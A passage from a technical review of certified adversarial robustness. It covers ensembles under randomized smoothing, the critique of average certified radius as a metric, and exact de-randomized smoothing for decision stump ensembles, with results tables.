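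Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, add a small model that predicts from each image where the sequential test should start. They report using 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods. *RRISE* (2026) points out that early stopping still requires running the network on noisy copies at test time. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of this sampling with an analytic calculation on class probabilities and cut the computation per image nearly tenfold.

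### The results in 2022

Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles on 500 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so each image counts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. They trained the networks with several methods. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalizes a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image, and SmoothAdv combines the noise with adversarial examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent.

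| Training | Networks | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 19.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
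| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 25.0 |

Which ensemble certifies the most images depends on the radius. Gaussian training gives the lowest ACR of the three training methods, but its ensemble certifies the most images up to radius 0.5. From radius 1.0, the SmoothAdv ensemble certifies the most, although it misclassifies nearly half of the unmodified images. The largest relative gain in certified accuracy that the paper reports is 45%, for the Gaussian ensemble at radius 1.75, where the number of certified images rises from 33 to 48.

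Horváth and colleagues trained 50 small Gaussian networks at σ = 0.25 and grouped them into ten ensembles of five. The average ACR rose from 0.435 to 0.499, while the standard deviation between individual networks was only 0.005, so luck with the random seed does not explain the gain. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five networks, consistent with the variance formula. Under Gaussian training, an ensemble of three 20-layer networks outperformed a single 110-layer network that had about twice as many parameters as the three combined.

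On ImageNet, averaging three Consistency networks at σ = 1.0 gave an ACR of 1.11, a record at the time, compared with 1.02 for the best of the three alone. Averaging also worked with denoised smoothing. Using four denoisers in front of one ordinary classifier raised ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.378 to 0.445, though natural accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

Ten networks need ten times the computation, so Horváth and colleagues also certified single CIFAR-10 networks with a million noisy copies instead of 100,000. With Gaussian training, this raised ACR only to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. With Consistency training, it raised ACR from 0.708 to 0.752, almost level with the ensemble's 0.756, but certified accuracy at radii up to 1.5 rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. The ACR gain came mainly from an increase in the largest radius that can be certified, which allowed 14.6% of the images to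 be certified at radius 2.0, where none can be with 100,000 copies.

### The case against the average certified radius

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Müller, call on researchers to stop using ACR. They prove that a classifier that ignores its input can reach any ACR. If it always returns the most common class, its p_A is 1 on every image, and the certified radius for images in that class grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

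It grows very slowly, however. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a constant classifier at σ = 1.0 has an ACR of only 0.38 with 100,000 copies, and would need more than 10¹⁷ to reach the 0.84 of the best trained networks. Their example with two equally common classes is more worrying in practice. It compares a constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, at σ = 1:

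| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, although it is wrong on half of the images.

The shape of the radius formula causes this. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing to ACR, so raising its p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect. A training method can therefore achieve a high ACR by raising p_A further on easy images and neglecting hard ones.

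Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the leading methods, which left more CIFAR-10 images with a p_A near 0 and more with a p_A near 1 than Gaussian training did. To show how much neglecting hard images could achieve by itself, they modified Gaussian training. Partway through, they discarded every training image whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. They then sampled images with large radii more often and searched for noise that would still fool the network on easy images.

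At σ = 1.0, only 58% of the training images remained, yet ACR reached 0.844. At σ = 0.5, ACR reached 0.760, while natural accuracy fell to 59.3%, from 68.7% with Gaussian training. Both ACRs were the highest in the comparison, which covered single-network methods but not ensembles. In 2022, Horváth and colleagues had reported an ACR of 0.855 at σ = 1.0, though on only 500 images.

The results for the individual steps complicate the argument a little. At σ = 0.5, discarding the hard images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy at every listed radius above 0 and hardly changed natural accuracy. Most of the loss at small radii appeared only with the search for difficult noise. Ignoring hard training images can thus help at small radii as well as large ones, at least at moderate noise.

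As a replacement, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many noisy copies. For each p from 0.5 to 1, this gives the share of images with a success probability of at least p. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every p. Readers can also convert the distribution into certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network again. With 100 copies, α = 0.01 and σ = 1.0, for example, certifying radius 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81, which Sun and colleagues' own model reaches on 31.6% of the images. However, the curves of two models often cross, and then neither counts as better. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when everyone uses the same number of copies and the same α.

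### The ensembles judged without ACR

Sun and colleagues also surveyed 13 papers from 2020 to 2024. Seven, including the 2022 ensemble paper, claimed state-of-the-art results based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The ensemble paper's tables show how much of its result depends on the metric. With σ and the number of copies fixed, certified accuracy at a given radius measures the share of images above a certain p_A, so a model with higher certified accuracy at every radius also does better on the proposed replacement for ACR, at least at the points in the table.

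At σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks is more accurate than a single one at all eight listed radii, by 3 to 8 points. Ensembles are also more accurate at every radius at the other two noise levels. Ensembling therefore raised ACR without the loss of natural accuracy that came from switching from Gaussian training to Consistency or SmoothAdv.

At σ = 0.5, consistency ensembles also certify more images than the single network at every listed radius, though only three more at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.0, they certify fewer images than the single network at three radii, by three images at most.

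SmoothAdv ensembles gain mainly at larger radii. At σ = 0.5, they certify one fewer image at radius 0 and one fewer at radius 0.5, a negligible difference. At σ = 1.0, averaging raises ACR only from 0.844 to 0.855 and lowers certified accuracy at four of the eleven listed radii. Yet this ensemble is the source of the CIFAR-10 record of 0.86 in the paper's abstract, so the criticism of ACR applies much more to that record than to the Gaussian results.

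The ImageNet record of 1.11 is better supported, since the ensemble of three Consistency networks outperformed the best single one at every listed radius. Even so, a single network trained with MACER, which directly optimizes an estimate of the certified radius, had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble at radius 0 (48% compared with 44.6%) and radius 0.5 (43% compared with 40.2%).

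## Exact smoothing for ensembles of decision stumps

Smoothing a neural network requires sampling, but for some simpler models the success probability is easy to calculate exactly. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) introduced DRS, a method that does this for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split that compares one feature with one threshold.

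They chose tree-based models because banks and hospitals use them for high-stakes decisions. These models do well on tabular data, and people can inspect their rules, but their lead in accuracy is no longer secure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabICL, a neural network pretrained for tables, averaged 88.8% accuracy on 24 datasets, compared with 86.2% for the boosted trees of the XGBoost library.

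### Certifying trees before 2022

Tree ensembles also have adversarial examples. Most early methods for certifying the robustness of these ensembles dealt with l∞ perturbations, where an attacker can change each feature independently by up to ε. For an ensemble of stumps, the worst case is then the sum of the worst cases for each feature. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) used this to compute the exact l∞ robustness of boosted stumps.

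Under l1 and l2 distance, the features share one perturbation budget, so moving one feature further leaves less for the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On lp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that exact verification is then NP-complete even for stumps, because the attacker faces a knapsack problem. Crossing a threshold changes the score and uses part of the budget, depending on the distance to the threshold. The attacker wants the set of crossings that shifts the score furthest in their favor without exceeding the budget.

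Wang and colleagues' approximate verifier divides the attacker's budget into small steps and goes through the features one by one, recording the lowest score an attacker could reach with each amount of budget. It rounds in the attacker's favour, so its certificates are valid. On a shoe-image task, it failed to certify 10.55% of the images against l1 changes, compared with 10.45% for an exact integer program, and it ran about 80 times as fast as that program. Wang and colleagues also trained stumps to do well under this verifier, and those models are the main baseline for DRS.

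### From stumps to a radius

A stump ensemble averages the outputs of its stumps, each between 0 and 1, and predicts class 1 if the average exceeds one half. DRS certifies its smoothed version in four steps:

1. Merge all stumps that use the same feature into one piecewise constant function. Two stumps that split income at 30,000 and at 60,000, for instance, become one function with three levels.
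2. Compute the probability that the noisy feature lands on each level. For Gaussian noise, this is the difference between two values of Φ.
3. Go through the features one at a time, keeping a table with the probability of every possible running total. For each total and each level of the next feature, multiply the two probabilities and add the product to the entry for the new total.
4. Add up the probabilities of all final totals on the winning side of one half. The sum is p_A, which the usual formula turns into a radius.

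The multiplication is valid because the noise on different features is independent. Two stumps on the same feature receive the same noise, so they have to be merged first. The number of possible totals could still grow exponentially with the number of features, so Horváth and colleagues round each stump's outputs to a grid of 100 steps. The calculation is exact for the rounded ensemble, and finer grids changed the results only slightly on handwritten digits.

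Suppose three equal stumps on different features all vote for class A, and the input lies 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 beyond their thresholds. With σ = 0.5, the stumps keep their votes under noise with probabilities Φ(0.6) = 0.726, Φ(1.6) = 0.945 and Φ(0.2) = 0.579. The table for step 3 then fills up as follows:

| Stumps processed | No votes for A | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
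| 1 | 0.274 | 0.726 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.299 | 0.686 | – |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.397 |

Class A has a majority with probability 0.462 + 0.397 = 0.859, so the certified l2 radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.859), or about 0.54.

Without noise, an attacker could flip the majority vote by moving two features by just over 0.1 and 0.3, a distance of about 0.32. The smoothed classifier would still return class A there, with probability 0.72. The certificate therefore applies to the smoothed model, not the original vote. As usual, the radius is a lower bound. The smallest change that flips the smoothed classifier in this example has length about 0.63.

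For l1 certificates, DRS adds uniform noise between −λ and λ to each feature, and the radius is 2λ(p_A − ½), which is at most λ. Only step 2 of the procedure changes. Neither kind of certificate has an error probability α, and the procedure never abstains for lack of samples, though floating-point rounding could still cause errors.

### Training stumps for noise

An ordinary stump sends each training example to one side of its threshold. Under noise with σ = 0.5, an example that lies 0.3 above the threshold counts as 0.726 of an example on the right and 0.274 of one on the left. Horváth and colleagues add up these fractions for each class and set each side's output to the share of class 1 there. They choose the threshold that minimizes the entropy of the classes on the two sides, and prove that this threshold and these outputs together maximize the expected log-likelihood of the labels under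 noise. The basic ensemble has at most one such stump per feature, all with equal weight.

Training on the exact noise distribution worked better than training on random noisy copies of the data. On a breast cancer dataset at σ = 1, exact training certified 86.1% of the test cases at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 75.2% for noisy copies and 25.5% for clean data.

Stumps trained independently do not correct each other's mistakes, so Horváth and colleagues adapted two boosting methods. RobTreeBoost adds stumps that reduce the ensemble's remaining error, measured at the output that determines whether an example can be certified. A target radius of σ requires a p_A of 0.84, so for an example of class 1, RobTreeBoost uses the output that the ensemble exceeds 84% of the time. The next stump fits the difference between this output and the label.

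RobAdaBoost trains 20 stump ensembles in sequence, each time giving more weight to the training examples that the latest ensemble could not certify at the target radius. The 20 smoothed ensembles then take a weighted vote. To certify the result, the program sorts the ensembles that voted for the winning class by their certified radii, largest first, and adds up their weights until the sum exceeds half of the total weight. The certified radius of the vote is the radius of the last ensemble added. This is a weighted form of the sound voting rule that Mangal and colleagues proposed as an alternative to cascades.

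### Results on numerical features

The table gives certified accuracy in percent. All five tasks have two classes and features scaled between 0 and 1. The boosted models use RobTreeBoost on the two medical datasets and RobAdaBoost on the images.

| Norm | Dataset | Radius | Wang and colleagues | DRS, independent stumps | DRS, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Breast cancer | 1.0 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
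| l1 | Diabetes | 0.05 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| l1 | Shoes | 0.5 | 67.8 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| l1 | Digits 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 98.1 |
| l1 | Digits 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| l2 | Breast cancer | 0.7 | 60.6 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| l2 | Diabetes | 0.05 | – | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| l2 | Shoes | 0.4 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| l2 | Digits 1 vs. 5 | 0.8 | 63.4 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| l2 | Digits 2 vs. 6 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

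DRS has the higher certified accuracy in every comparison. Wang and colleagues evaluated their l1 models with the exact integer program, so the baseline's l1 figures are its true robustness, and a tighter verifier cannot explain the l1 gains. Those gains must come from the models, which DRS smooths and trains differently. The DRS models are also larger, with more than 500 stumps for the digits 2 and 6, compared with 20 or 40 in the baseline. For l2, the baseline figures come from the approximate verifier, so loose bounds may account for part of the fourfold gain on those digits.

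The same models had the following natural accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | Standard training | Wang and colleagues, l1 | Wang and colleagues, l2 | DRS independent, l1 | DRS independent, l2 | DRS boosted, l1 | DRS boosted, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3 | 98.5 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.7 | 72.7 | – | 76.0 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| Shoes | 95.0 | 87.6 | 75.5 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 91.0 |
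| Digits 1 vs. 5 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 86.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.3 |

On the shoes dataset, DRS has 4.0 to 9.2 points less natural accuracy than standard training. On the other four datasets it loses at most 3.3 points and sometimes beats standard training, but that comparison slightly overstates how well DRS does. Wang and colleagues' ordinary boosted stumps reached 97.2% on the digits 2 and 6 and 78.6% on diabetes. Compared with their stumps, boosted DRS loses at most about one point on the four datasets other than shoes.

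The medical test sets contain only about 140 and 150 patients, and the perfect score on breast cancer depends on the split. Over five splits, the independent stumps averaged 95.2% natural accuracy with l1 noise and 93.3% with l2 noise. The image results varied by less than a point. The radii for images are small, and none exceeds the change of a single pixel from black to white.

### What exact computation adds

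Horváth and colleagues also certified the same stumps by sampling. On the digits 1 and 5 at σ = 0.5, sampling with 100,000 noisy copies per image certified 78.1% of the images at l2 radius 1.5, compared with 79.0% for the exact method. At radius 2.0, which is above the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ, sampling certified none of the images and the exact method certified 65.3%. For l1, the two methods differed by at most half a percentage point at every listed radius, because the l1 formula does not rise steeply as p_A approaches 1.

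Exact certification saves time at every radius. It took about 0.65 milliseconds per image, several orders of magnitude less than sampling. Independent stumps took at most 32 seconds to train and 6 seconds to certify on a whole test set, while RobAdaBoost took 9 to 13 minutes to train.

Exact smoothing removes the limit that sampling places on the certified radius, which makes the average certified radius even easier to inflate. Stumps trained on clean images of the digits 2 and 6 and then smoothed at σ = 4 gave every image the same label. Their accuracy was 51.9%, but their average certified radius was 12.2. Stumps trained for the noise had an accuracy of 95.1% and an average certified radius of 1.65.

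Heavier noise affects stumps differently from neural networks. These are the results for independent stumps on the digits 2 and 6, in percent:

| Noise | Natural accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, λ = 1 | 96.2 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l1, λ = 4 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 88.7 | 76.0 |
| l1, λ = 16 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
| l2, σ = 0.25 | 96.3 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
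| l2, σ = 0.5 | 95.8 | 81.9 | 46.4 | 7.4 |
| l2, σ = 1 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 40.3 | 5.4 |
| l2, σ = 4 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 36.6 | 4.9 |

Natural accuracy hardly falls in either case, partly because an exact calculation can distinguish a success probability of 0.501 from one half, where sampling would usually abstain. For l1, heavier noise gives much larger radii on this dataset with almost no loss of accuracy, although on the digits 1 and 5 natural accuracy drops from 97.0% at λ = 8 to 90.4% at λ = 16. For l2, noise above σ = 0.5 brings no gain at these radii. The zero for σ = 0.25 at radius 2.0 is probably an artefact of computer arithmetic, since a radius of 8σ requires p_A to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

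The l1 result arises because training at λ = 2 placed every threshold below −1 or above 1.9, outside the pixel range of 0 to 1. Noise never pushes a black pixel past a threshold of 2, but it pushes a white pixel past it a quarter of the time, and the smoothed classifier can use that difference. Without noise, all images fall on the same side of each threshold, so the original ensemble would give them all the same label.

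### Categorical features

Gaussian noise does not apply to categorical features such as occupation or marital status, which are common in tables. DRS adds no noise to these features. Instead, it computes the most that a change of category in each one could move the ensemble's average towards the wrong class. It adds up the r₀ largest effects, shifts the output distribution by that amount, and computes p_A from the result. The certificate covers any change to at most r₀ categorical features combined with any change to the numerical ones within the radius. According to Horváth and colleagues, no earlier method offered such joint certificates.

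They tested it on predicting whether incomes exceed $50,000 from US census data (8 categorical and 6 numerical features) and on predicting loan defaults (13 categorical and 7 numerical features). The table shows certified accuracy averaged over the two classes, in percent. Numerical features are in units of their standard deviation.

| Features used | Categories changed | Income, l2 radius 0 | Income, 0.5 | Loans, l2 radius 0 | Loans, 0.5 |
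|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | – | 74.9 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 33.3 |
| Both | 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| Both | 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 41.7 |
| Both | 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 23.8 |

If an attacker cannot alter the categorical features, using them makes the model more accurate and more robust to changes in the numerical features. The certificates are weak against changes to the categorical features. When a single one can change, the loan model scores barely above 50% on this measure, which a classifier that always gave the same answer would score at any radius.

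### Beyond stumps

The score of a stump ensemble is a sum of functions of one feature each, so it cannot represent a feature whose higher values raise the risk for some people and lower it for others. Deeper trees can, but they break the independence that the calculation needs. DRS can handle a single tree of any depth, or several trees if no two of them use the same feature, but ordinary boosted trees routinely reuse features.

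Horváth and colleagues think this limitation matters little in practice because Wang and colleagues found deeper trees to be much less robust than stumps. That evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues' robust tree ensembles had only five trees each, and their training used a looser bound than the one for stumps.

Later work certifies ensembles of deeper trees directly, without smoothing. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) lets trees share a feature but keeps that feature's thresholds in different trees more than twice the attacker's budget apart. An attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, so the verifier can analyse the trees separately and combine the results. This takes polynomial time for l∞ changes. The problem remains NP-hard for l1 and l2, but the paper's algorithm is fast in practice. *Verifiable Learning for Robust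 Tree Ensembles* (2023) had introduced the idea for trees that take a majority vote, with a limited loss of accuracy.

Exact verification is still slow for ordinary tree ensembles. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds that grow exponentially with model size. No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on the DRS results for l1 and l2 changes, partly because recent work certifies other properties. *CERBO* (2026) certifies that people rejected by a boosted-tree model can take some action that would reverse the decision. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) gives robustness radii, but it measures them by the paths that inputs take through the trees, and they apply to a linear model built from those paths rather than to the forest.
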